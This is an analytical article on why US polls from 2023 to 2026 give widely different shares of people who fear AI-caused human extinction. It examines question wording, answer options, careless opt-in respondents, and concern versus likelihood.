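The Argument polled registered voters and Quinnipiac polled all adults, but that difference can't explain the whole gap, even if unregistered people are more afraid. If three in ten adults are unregistered, and all of them expect extinction along with 27% of registered adults, the total is 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 49%, still 24 points below Quinnipiac's figure. Voters also don't seem calmer about AI in general. The AI Policy Institute's likely voters were, if anything, slightly more concerned than Pew's adults.

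### Are young people really twice as worried?

The best reason to suspect YouGov's data is the age gap. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Opt-in panels do worst with young adults, even though, as Pew Research Center notes, one of their selling points is that they can supply many interviews with small groups.

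Careless answering could also explain the pattern across YouGov's nine causes. According to YouGov, the age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion as for AI, and there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Young people may have reasons to worry more about AI, but it is harder to explain why they would worry more about aliens. Careless answers raise the figures for rare fears and have little effect on those for common ones. About two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, so fewer people were left who could report that concern falsely.

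If 15% of the young respondents were careless, as in Pew's study, and all of them ended up in the concerned category, the formula implies that 53% of the sincere respondents were concerned, rather than 60%. YouGov's Holocaust poll implies a higher careless share. It found 48% of respondents under 30 against legal abortion, compared with Pew's 23%, and careless answers alone could explain that difference only if at least 32% of those respondents were careless. Applying that share to the AI question lowers the 60% to 41%, which would eliminate most of the gap with older people.

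But the nuclear result makes it hard to believe the worst case, in which careless answers explain the whole gap. That case assumes that sincere young people share the views of people over 65, and I also assume that careless ones choose a concerned answer equally often for every cause. Since young and old were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, careless respondents must have chosen a concerned answer about 66% of the time. To raise concern about AI from the older group's 30% to the young group's 60%, the careless share of young respondents would then have to be (60 − 30) / (66 − 30), or 83%. At least some of the gap must therefore be real, unless careless respondents answer differently about AI and nuclear weapons.

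Random samples give a mixed answer on age:

- In the summer of 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 30% of those 65 and over. The 17-point gap is outside its margin of about 11 points. On AI's effect on the environment the two groups were 32 points apart, so a gap as large as YouGov's can occur without an opt-in panel.
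- Pew's panel also points to growing worry among the young. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that their concern has kept climbing while the national figure has been flat since 2023.
- Quinnipiac found no such gap by telephone in March 2026. Some 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and Texas Scorecard describes the concern as consistent across age groups. With four fifths of everyone concerned, though, that question left little room for any group to stand out.

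Young adults probably are more worried than their grandparents, but by less than YouGov's two-to-one ratio suggests. Any exaggeration has little effect on the national figure, because adults under 30 are only about a fifth of the adult population. Even if their extra 30 points were entirely false, YouGov's 46% in 2023 would fall by about six points, to 40%.

### Has a probability panel asked about catastrophe?

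The clearest test of the opt-in explanation would be to put YouGov's question to a recruited probability panel. The main panels came close in 2026 but did not ask it. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, at the height of the public argument over extinction, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow reports their views on the speed of AI development, the government's priorities, the parties and the use of AI in the midterm election, but gives no figure for how many fear a catastrophe.

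On the nearest item, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers. A person who thinks the danger is remote can still want the government to guard against it, so the answers on control don't show that eight in ten adults fear for humanity.

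Pew's published results from June 2026, based on 3,488 adults, cover feelings about AI in daily life and its effect on jobs. Pew lists other questions from the same survey as held for later release. In its two waves, Annenberg asked about thirteen areas that AI might affect, from medical research to children's safety online, and human survival was not one of them.

That leaves Quinnipiac as the only pollster in the opening table known to have asked a random sample about human survival in 2026. It asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to worry about than the end of the human race. AP-NORC uses a monthly survey that NORC runs for several clients at once, so a pollster or newspaper could have YouGov's exact wording tested on a random sample within weeks.

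## Do "extinction", "threat" and "destroy humanity" measure the same fear?

Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone can call human extinction unlikely and still be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", in Quinnipiac's words. The two figures don't conflict for people like this, who belong in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in The Argument's 27%.

Questions about AI catastrophe differ in the outcome they name, the verb ("will", "could" or "could potentially"), the time frame and the cause (AI acting alone, people using AI, or technology in general). Pollsters usually vary several of these at once, so the effect of each is hard to isolate.

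### The wording behind the headlines

News reports are a poor guide to what respondents heard or read. In May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed with a statement in an Ipsos poll for Reuters, which reported that they believed AI could threaten civilization. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* used both "human civilization" and "humanity's future" for the same result, and added that 22% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Ipsos wrote in its own summary that the uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful that they "would risk humankind's future". That summary appears in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024. Ipsos's wording is vaguer than a threat to civilization, and far from human extinction.

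The 53% from October 2025 went through a similar change. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked people how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", and the last was "AI will destroy humanity". About 20% called this very likely and 34% somewhat likely. Android Central reported that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day and that most expect it to surpass ordinary people. But 61% of the same respondents said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

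In January 2023, Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. When it asked the same question in 2015, the figure was 44%. Most of the rise was in the "very worried" group, which grew from 16% to 25%. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters an almost identical question, and 76% were concerned.

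YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (early 2026) asked about the end of the human race, as YouGov's regular question does, but replaced AI with "a technology". The table lists these questions with others from the opening table, starting with the narrowest outcomes.

| Poll | Outcome | Verb | Horizon | Cause | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | End of the human race on Earth | Will | None | AI | 45% concerned |
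| YouGov, Feb–March 2026 | End of the human race on Earth | Will | None | A technology | 41% concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, Oct 2025 | Destruction of humanity | Will | "At some point in the future" | AI | 53% likely |
| Monmouth University Poll, Jan 2023 | Threat to the existence of the human race | Could | "Eventually" | Machines with AI | 55% worried |
| AI Policy Institute, in AI Impacts, July 2023 | Threat to the existence of the human race | Could | "Eventually" | AI | 76% concerned |
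| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Threat to human survival | Could potentially | – | Future AI systems | 73% concerned |
| Ipsos for Reuters, May 2023 | Risk to humankind's future | Could | – | Uncontrollable effects of AI | 61% agree |
| AI Policy Institute, in AI Impacts, July 2023 | A catastrophic event | Could | – | AI, by accident | 86% likely |
| CBS News, Sept 2026 | Harm to people | Will | – | AI models acting on their own | "Most" worried |

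The Ipsos row follows the firm's summary and the CBS row follows the broadcaster's article, so the wording that respondents saw may differ slightly.

### Why a broader outcome should give a higher figure

The outcomes fit inside one another. If AI drives humanity extinct, it has also ended civilization, caused a catastrophe and harmed people. The reverse doesn't hold, because civilization could collapse and leave survivors, and a catastrophe could kill millions without ending civilization. So for any consistent person,

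P(extinction) ≤ P(end of civilization) ≤ P(catastrophic event) ≤ P(harm to people).

Suppose a pollster counts everyone who puts an outcome's probability above some level, say 50%. Anyone above that level for extinction must also be above it for a catastrophic event, which is the broader outcome, so the share expecting a catastrophic event can't be lower than the share expecting extinction, whatever level the pollster picks.

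The rule holds strictly only for questions about likelihood. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, and a person may reasonably worry more about a small chance of extinction than about a large chance of minor harm. The word "threat" is also hard to fit to the rule, because it already means something that only might happen.

The best evidence on whether these phrases measure the same fear comes from polls that asked the same people about two outcomes. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 86% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, while 76% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race. The figures fall to 53% and 43% if only "extremely" and "very" count, so the gap is ten points either way. Yahoo/YouGov found the same gap when it asked how likely two outcomes were, with 63% thinking it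 likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

Two other comparisons show larger drops, but the questions in each differed in more than the outcome they described. In March 2023, according to AI Impacts, 56% of Public First's respondents were worried about AI as a danger over the next 50 years, and only 28% saw a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilization. The second question asked about risk rather than worry. In October 2025, half of the adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll called it very likely that advanced AI without safeguards would significantly harm humanity. That month, only 20% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents called the destruction of humanity very likely. Both pollsters asked about likelihood and used "will", but the Future of Life Institute's phrase "without safeguards" could lead people to imagine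 a world where nobody is trying to prevent the harm.

A reasonable guess is that making a question's wording one step more severe changes the result by ten points, and that the difference between "harm" and "destroy" may be 20 to 30 points.

### Respondents don't always follow the logic

Yahoo/YouGov also asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity as a whole. Anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity should answer "mostly negative", but only 47% did, while 53% rated the destruction of humanity likely. At least 6% of the sample must therefore have rated it likely without answering "mostly negative". Some of them may have been among the 13% who were not sure about the effect, since the list of predictions had no "not sure" option.

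Respondents also rated conflicting predictions as likely. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents rated both likely. Between 53% and 64% rated each of the five predictions likely, including one that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change. This looks partly like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Many people seem to have judged each prediction by how plausible it sounded, without checking it against the others.

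Comparisons between pollsters are even less consistent. In 2023 the broadest outcome, a catastrophic event, had the highest figure at 86%, and the narrowest, the end of the human race, had the lowest at 46%, but the outcomes in between did not follow this order. AI Impacts lists a Quinnipiac telephone poll from May 2023 in which 54% said AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% said it would benefit humanity. The AI Policy Institute's figure for a threat to the existence of the human race was 22 points higher than Quinnipiac's 54%, even though "danger to humanity" is the broader outcome. Quinnipiac's figure was probably lower because its question also offered a favourable answer.

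Polls that ask about the same outcome can differ as much as polls that ask about different ones. Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute used nearly identical words about the existence of the human race, six months apart, and their figures differ by 21 points. The answer options could explain much of that gap, since the institute offered three levels of concern and one unconcerned answer, while Monmouth offered two of each.

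Polls can disagree even when they use nearly the same wording. In June and July 2023, three pollsters asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, repeating it almost word for word. It said that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AI Impacts, 55% agreed in YouGov's poll, 59% in a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and 70% in the AI Policy Institute's. The institute ran its poll with YouGov, so the lowest and highest figures came from the same survey firm. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures still differed, at about 75%, 69% and 86% respectively. A 15-point gap between two polls is therefore weak evidence that their outcome words matter, because a gap that large can occur with nearly the same wording.

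### Does the outcome explain the low and high polls?

The Argument asked about human extinction and YouGov asks about the end of the human race, which are the same event. The severity of the outcome therefore can't explain the 18-point gap between The Argument's 27% and YouGov's 45% in spring 2026. The gap probably exists because The Argument asked how likely the outcome was, while YouGov asked how concerned people were about it.

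Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument both asked about likelihood, but their figures are 26 points apart, and the outcome word may be part of the reason. "Extinct" has one meaning, whereas a person could say that AI will "destroy humanity" and mean that it will ruin human relationships, work or culture. Respondents to the "destroy humanity" question had just answered several questions about emotional and romantic bonds with chatbots, so this reading would have come easily to some of them. But the outcome word can't account for all 26 points, because the polls were seven months apart and Yahoo/YouGov offered no "not sure" option, which pushed everyone towards one side or the other.

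At the high end, Quinnipiac's question covers a broader outcome than YouGov's and makes a weaker claim about it. YouGov's phrase, "will cause the end of the human race", describes an event, while Quinnipiac's, "could potentially threaten human survival", describes a possible danger. "Could", "potentially" and "threaten" each weaken the claim, so it is true even if the chance of disaster is one in a hundred.

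Polls from early 2023 suggest that such weak wording raises the figure less than one would expect. Monmouth found 55% for "could eventually pose a threat", nine points more than the 46% YouGov found in April for "will cause the end". But YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and Monmouth did not. Among people with an opinion, the figures were about 56% for Monmouth and 53% or 49% in YouGov's two April polls. That difference of three to seven points is hard to distinguish from chance, since Monmouth's margin of error alone is 5.7 points. Monmouth also polled more than two months earlier, so if worry rose in between, its figure would have been somewhat higher in April.

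The same adjustment for September 2026 leaves a larger difference. Quinnipiac's figure becomes about 74%. If 18% of YouGov's respondents were still unsure, as in the spring, the YouGov estimate of 48–55% becomes 59–67%. The remaining gap of 7 to 16 points would reflect the milder outcome, the weaker verb and any effect of interviewing by telephone. Comparing these polls can't show how much each contributed, because Quinnipiac softened the outcome and the verb together.

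### By when?

Most of these questions have no deadline, and three of them invite respondents to think of the distant future with "eventually" or "at some point". This matters because small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

If the annual risk *r* is 1%, the chance of AI catastrophe is about 10% over ten years, 40% over fifty, 50% over 69 and 63% over a century. Someone who believes this should call catastrophe unlikely in the next decade but likely "at some point in the future".

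In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the risk of extinction from AI over two time frames. According to AI Impacts, it estimated that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The longer time frame added 13 points, but even 22% was far below the 53% that Yahoo/YouGov later found with a question that set no deadline.

Yahoo/YouGov's respondents may well have been thinking of the distant future. Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own life, so at least 21% of the sample thought the destruction of humanity was likely but didn't expect AI to be mostly bad for them. Those answers are consistent if a person expects the destruction to come after their own death. They could also be another case of respondents considering each question separately.

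Other features of a question can affect the answers more than its deadline does. In two 2023 polls, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI at 15% by 2100 (Rethink Priorities) and at 1% over the next hundred years (Public First). Public First got the lower number even though it allowed 23 more years. Three of its six answer options were 1% or less, which probably affected the median more than the deadline did.

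### AI, its users or technology in general

Causes can be nested in the same way as outcomes. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race has reason to be concerned that "a technology" will. YouGov's figure for "a technology" should therefore be at least as high as its figure for AI.

The figure for the broader cause was 41% in February and March 2026, compared with 43% for AI in YouGov's June 2025 poll and 45% in spring 2026. The four-point difference from the spring poll is within the margin of error of about five points, so it is safe to conclude only that the broader cause did not raise the figure. Among people with an opinion, AI is again higher, by six or seven points, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

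The inconsistency is much larger for nuclear weapons, which are also a technology. About two thirds of Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned nuclear weapons would cause the end of the human race. Someone who considered every way technology could kill everyone should be at least that concerned about technology as a whole, so respondents evidently weren't doing this. They had already answered questions in YouGov's survey about smartphones, television, sleep habits and dating, and may have pictured those when they read "a technology". A named danger is easier to imagine than a general category, so a narrower cause can produce more concern.

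People also disagree about who would do the damage. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September 2026 which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore probably includes many people who were thinking of wars, weapons or terrorists, so it can't be read as the share of Americans who fear that AI will act against humans on its own. The Argument's "because of AI" and YouGov's "AI will cause" are ambiguous in the same way, although both sound more like AI acting alone.

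CBS News asked about a narrow cause, AI models acting on their own, and a broad outcome, harm to people. The narrow cause should lower the figure and the broad outcome should raise it, so we can't tell from the wording alone whether its finding that "most" Americans worry about this should be higher or lower than the other polls' results. The AI Policy Institute's question about a catastrophic event also ruled out deliberate misuse, with the word "accidentally". It still produced the highest figure in the table, which suggests that respondents paid more attention to the catastrophe than to its cause.

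### Do the same people worry?

If two questions measure the same fear at different strengths, the groups that worry more on one should also worry more on the other. Political groups fit this pattern. In 2023, the right was more concerned than the left, slightly on YouGov's question and by a wider margin on Ipsos's. The Hill reported that about 70% of 2020 Trump voters agreed with Ipsos's statement about humanity's future, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By September 2026, the left was more worried on both YouGov's question and Politico's question about the destruction of humanity.

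The polls disagree about which age groups worry more. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of the youngest adults were concerned, against 30% of the oldest. Three months earlier, Monmouth University Poll had found the opposite, with 46% of adults under 35 worried about a threat to the existence of the human race, 55% of those aged 35 to 54, and 61% of those aged 55 or over. (The release describes worry as decreasing with age, but the figures rise, and they average out at the overall 55% only in that order.) The age groups in a sample of 805 are small, and the 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest is barely outside the margin of error. But Monmouth's 2015 poll also found older people more worried, by 49% to 42%.

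Careless answers by young volunteers could explain why YouGov's figure for the young was higher than Monmouth's, but not why its figure for older people was only about half of Monmouth's. Perhaps many older Americans accept that AI could become a threat to human existence but don't expect it to end the human race, in which case the two questions measure different things for them. Monmouth's telephone interviews, which offered no "not sure" option, could also explain the gap.

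Only a randomised experiment can isolate the effect of the outcome word. A pollster would randomly split one sample, ask half about "human extinction" and half about "a threat to human survival", and keep the verb, time horizon, cause and answer options the same. Yahoo/YouGov ran this kind of test in its October 2025 survey, in a question about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. Half the sample read a quotation from President Trump in favour of the project before answering and half did not, and disapproval was 59% and 57% respectively. All respondents saw the same wording about AI. With about 885 people in each half, the survey could have detected any difference larger than about six points between "destroy humanity" and "cause human extinction".

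## Are people who are concerned also people who think it likely?

Pollsters can ask how worried people are about an outcome or how probable they think it is. YouGov's regular question asks how concerned people are "about the possibility" that AI will end the human race. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a study for Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out that people could answer such a question according to how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some combination of these.

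The difference between being concerned about extinction and thinking it likely matters most when the probability is low. A woman who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5% would truthfully call extinction unlikely. But she can reasonably be very concerned, because a 5% chance of losing about eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, more than the population of the United States. People think the same way about a lump that has a 5% chance of being cancer. Conversely, a man who expects AI to cause human extinction in ten thousand years may call it likely without being concerned about it.

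In September 2026, many Americans seem to have reacted as she would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers discuss a 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher chance of an AI catastrophe. Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views by then. SmarterArticles reports that a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at better than one in ten. Anyone who accepted odds of 10% or 20% and panicked was very concerned about something that, on those odds, probably won't happen.

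The ambiguity probably doesn't inflate YouGov's figure by much. If people were only answering how bad extinction would be, the cause wouldn't matter, because extinction is equally bad whatever causes it. Yet in April 2023, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and only 25% about aliens. Someone who answered purely on severity should have been concerned about all nine causes in that survey, but only 10% of respondents were. The true share of people who answered this way could be somewhat higher, since YouGov didn't ask people how concerned they were about a cause they had just called impossible. Still, most respondents evidently took probability into account.

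A pollster can avoid the problem by asking about likelihood and severity separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions a study that compared US voters with AI experts on both. The voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more impactful than the experts did.

### The same people, asked both questions

On 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely each of the nine causes was to end the human race, and then how concerned they were about it. It reported both figures for six of the causes.

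| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat likely | Concern minus likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| World war | 66% | 67% | −1 |
| AI | 46% | 44% | +2 |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% | −20 |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The two questions gave almost the same results for AI. On concern, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while on likelihood, 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". AI ranked fifth of nine on concern but seventh on likelihood, because an act of God and an asteroid impact ranked below it on concern and above it on likelihood.

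The answers about an act of God are the clearest evidence that people can think a catastrophe likely without being concerned about it. At least 20% of the sample thought God was likely to end the human race but weren't concerned. Perhaps they trusted God's reasons, or saw no point in worrying about something nobody could prevent. Neither attitude applies as easily to AI, which companies choose to build.

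In YouGov's poll, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it likely, but these similar totals don't prove that the same people gave both answers. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 44% of the sample. Zero overlap, which nobody would expect in practice, is possible because 10% said AI could not end humanity, and the other 90% could be split between 46% who were concerned and 44% who thought it likely.

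Age offers another hint that concern isn't just a restatement of likelihood. YouGov also asked about human extinction from any cause. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about it and 30% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years. Among those 65 and older, the figures were 29% and 13%. The two groups were therefore 33 points apart on concern but only 17 points apart on likelihood, and YouGov found that the difference in likelihood narrowed over longer periods. Young people may simply mind more, since they have more of their lives ahead of them. (Careless answers, which are more common among young volunteers, could have widened both gaps.)

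The Argument found 27% in spring 2026 and YouGov found 45%. The Argument asked about likelihood and YouGov about concern, but two other results count against this as the explanation for the 18-point gap. When YouGov put both questions about AI to the same people, with the same outcome and the same cause, the results differed by two points. And in October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov question about likelihood got 53%, which is higher than any national figure YouGov has published for concern.

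The type of question could still account for part of the 18-point gap. People who have just called something unlikely may feel they should seem unworried about it, so asking both questions together probably makes the answers more alike than they would be in separate polls. After three years of warnings, more people may also worry about AI while still thinking a catastrophe unlikely. But if the type of question alone explained all 18 points, the gap in 2023 should have been larger than two points.

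### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument's poll asked the same people about likelihood and about their top issues, which is close to asking about concern. Jain reports that 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI that highly, about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. The other 4% who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, and may have been thinking of jobs, data centres or their children's schools. So about a third of the voters who prioritised AI thought extinction likely, against 27% of everyone else. But because the percentages are rounded, the unrounded share among those who prioritised AI could be anywhere from about 15% to 55%. The poll therefore doesn't show whether they were more likely than other voters to expect extinction.

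Ranking an issue is also a much harder test than being concerned about it. A voter who is frightened of AI but can't pay the rent may well name prices and health care, and the poll's headline phrase, "don't care", would describe that voter unfairly. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared this with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, which polls had shown to be unpopular without showing how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

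A Rethink Priorities survey also suggests that people can be concerned about extinction when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise. On 14 April 2023, in the same week as YouGov's poll, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all, 28% worried at least "a fair amount", and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Their question covered every harm AI might do, so it should have produced more worry than YouGov's question about extinction, yet 46% of YouGov's respondents were concerned.

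The study also comes closest to answering the question directly, because the same respondents rated both their worry and the likelihood of extinction. Elsey and Moss used a regression to estimate how strongly each answer was associated with worry, holding constant the other answers and traits such as age and party. Respondents worried more if they thought extinction within fifty years was more likely, but worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good in general. Elsey and Moss suggest that ordinary harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction, but note that "more harm than good" may just be a catch-all for disliking AI.

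So the two groups overlap, but plenty of worried people are worried about something else.

### Asking for a number

A pollster can ask for a percentage instead of using words like "likely". In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the most common answer in the population would be about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%, and that about 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

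These averages differ so much because most answers are low and a minority are very high. Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%. The most common answer is 1%, the median (the middle answer) is 15%, and the mean is 26%. A journalist could report any of the three as what Americans think. The median best describes a typical person, and the mean is the worst choice because a few answers of 90% or 100% can raise it substantially.

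AI researchers' answers are skewed in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives results for 1,321 researchers who answered a 2023 survey about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The typical American therefore gave a higher number than the typical researcher, even though the researchers' question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline.

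Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard started, attendees gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the researchers' question. They had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

A percentage looks more precise than it is. Survey researchers have long noticed that some people answer "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, as in the everyday phrase "it's fifty-fifty". Suppose a fifth of Rethink's respondents did this. The mean for everyone else would then be 20%, since

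0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%.

The median would also fall, because all of those people gave answers above it. A separate "don't know" option would help, though some people would still say 50%.

Small probabilities are even harder to poll. In a public survey connected with its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2%. The institute later asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's hard to know which had the larger effect. Either way, most people clearly don't have a settled estimate of the chance of AI extinction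 for a pollster to record. Rethink Priorities itself warned that respondents may not grasp what different percentages imply.

The typical respondent thinks extinction is unlikely, whatever the question format. The medians of 15%, 2% and 1 in 30 million are all far below 50%, so none of these surveys supports the claim that most Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity this century.

This fits Rethink's April 2023 survey, in which only 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Someone who sees a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, and thinks the risk is the same every year, should see about a 2% chance within ten years and 10% within fifty. Few people with those estimates would call extinction even moderately likely within either period.

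Some respondents may have understated their own fears a little. Elsey and Moss also asked them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who fear looking unhinged will be franker about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who said they thought so themselves. This could equally mean that respondents were bad at guessing what strangers think, and Elsey and Moss could not tell which explanation was right.

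All of these public estimates are more than three years old. In November 2026, Kauk still cited Rethink's 2023 survey for how widely the public's estimates vary. The median may well have risen since 2023, particularly among liberals, whose concern has grown by 19 points in YouGov's polls. It may also have moved towards 10% or 20% in September, simply because those odds were in the news.

### Where does "likely" begin?

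Evidence from 2023 suggests that "somewhat likely" doesn't stand for a fixed range of percentages, so likelihood questions in words may not be comparable with those in numbers.

Many people who pick "not at all likely" must mean a small chance rather than none. About 66% of Americans chose that label on Rethink's ten-year question in April, but in June only about 13% gave extinction by 2100 a chance of exactly zero, and in YouGov's poll 10% called it impossible. The longer period explains only some of the difference.

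"Somewhat likely" is harder to pin down. A beta distribution, which is a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%, can approximate the full range of beliefs behind Rethink's June figures. With parameters 0.40 and 1.14, it has a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, like Rethink's estimates. It also puts 13% of people below half a percent, which agrees well with the 13% who would answer zero. If we assume that each poll's headline figure counts everyone above some probability and nobody below it, we can use this curve to estimate that probability for each poll.

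| Headline figure | Poll | Level that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 3% |
| 53% likely | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 13% |
| 45% concerned | YouGov, spring 2026 | 19% |
| 44% likely | YouGov, April 2023 | 20% |
| 27% likely | The Argument, in Jain | 40% |

Only about 21% of people on this curve put the chance of extinction above 50%. If "likely" meant "more likely than not", all three likelihood polls should have come out near 21%, but only The Argument's did. In the other two, "somewhat likely" seems to have included people who would put the chance at one in five or less. To fit this curve, "likely" would have to mean at least 13% in one poll and at least 40% in another, so it doesn't correspond to a single probability.

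The levels are rough, partly because the polls differ in their outcomes and deadlines. People should think an outcome more likely to happen "ever" than "by 2100", which would raise the levels for questions with no deadline. If Americans have become more pessimistic since 2023, the levels for the later polls should be higher too. Concern also depends on more than probability, and real answers bunch at round numbers like 10% and 50%, which a smooth curve doesn't capture.

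Even so, the calculation shows that the same people, holding the same beliefs, could produce both 27% and 73%. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity would be counted in Quinnipiac's majority but not in any other figure in the table. On this curve, 68% of Americans put the chance at 5% or more.

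## How do the answer options and the choice of cut-off change the headline?

The same poll can support both a reassuring headline and an alarming one. In Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico, respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The table shows the result at three possible cut-offs, using the shares reported in The Express Tribune. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none, so the remaining 15% or so presumably weren't sure. The last column excludes this unsure group.

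| Answers counted | Share of all adults | Share of adults who rated the risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 17% | 20% |
| "Almost certain" or "significant" | 37% | 44% |
| "Almost certain", "significant" or "moderate" | 63% | 74% |

The figures in this table run from 17% to 74%, a wider gap than between The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73%. The sample, date and question are the same for every figure, so the whole difference comes from which answers are counted.

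Politico chose the lowest cut-off, and there is a case for it. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a moderate risk of crashing, and a risk to everyone alive doesn't have to be large to be frightening. But this cut-off also counts people who pick "moderate" because they have no strong view and want something in the middle.

The strongest label, "almost certain", is no easier to interpret. It was chosen by 17% of Politico's respondents, but on the curve fitted to Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimates in the previous section, only about 3% of Americans put the chance of extinction above 90%. Opinion may have changed since 2023, but many of the people who chose "almost certain" were probably expressing alarm rather than estimating a probability.

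The cut-off also changes who seems worried. At the lowest cut-off, Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see a risk. Landymore reports an even split between them on "almost certain". So the extra worry among Harris voters came entirely from the "significant" and "moderate" answers, and a journalist who reported only the 17% who answered "almost certain" would have found no political divide.

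### What happens to people who aren't sure

Leaving out the 11% who weren't sure raises the share who are concerned in YouGov (2023), the November 2023 poll, from 43% to about 48%. In general, leaving out a share *d* who aren't sure turns a share *c* who are concerned into *c*/(1 − *d*). This adds more percentage points to high figures than to low ones. With 18% unsure, as in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 20% becomes 24% and 60% becomes 73%.

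The formula assumes that unsure people would split like everyone else if they had to choose. Two pairs of polls on other topics suggest that they don't always. In mid-September 2025, The Economist/YouGov (2025) asked about the direction of the country and offered "not sure" as an answer; 64% chose the wrong track, 28% the right direction and 8% "not sure". AP-NORC (2025) asked nearly the same question in the same week and recorded 75% for the wrong direction, 24% for the right one and less than half a percent for "don't know". Even if all of YouGov's unsure respondents had chosen "wrong track", its figure would have reached only 72%, though the remaining three-point gap could be chance.

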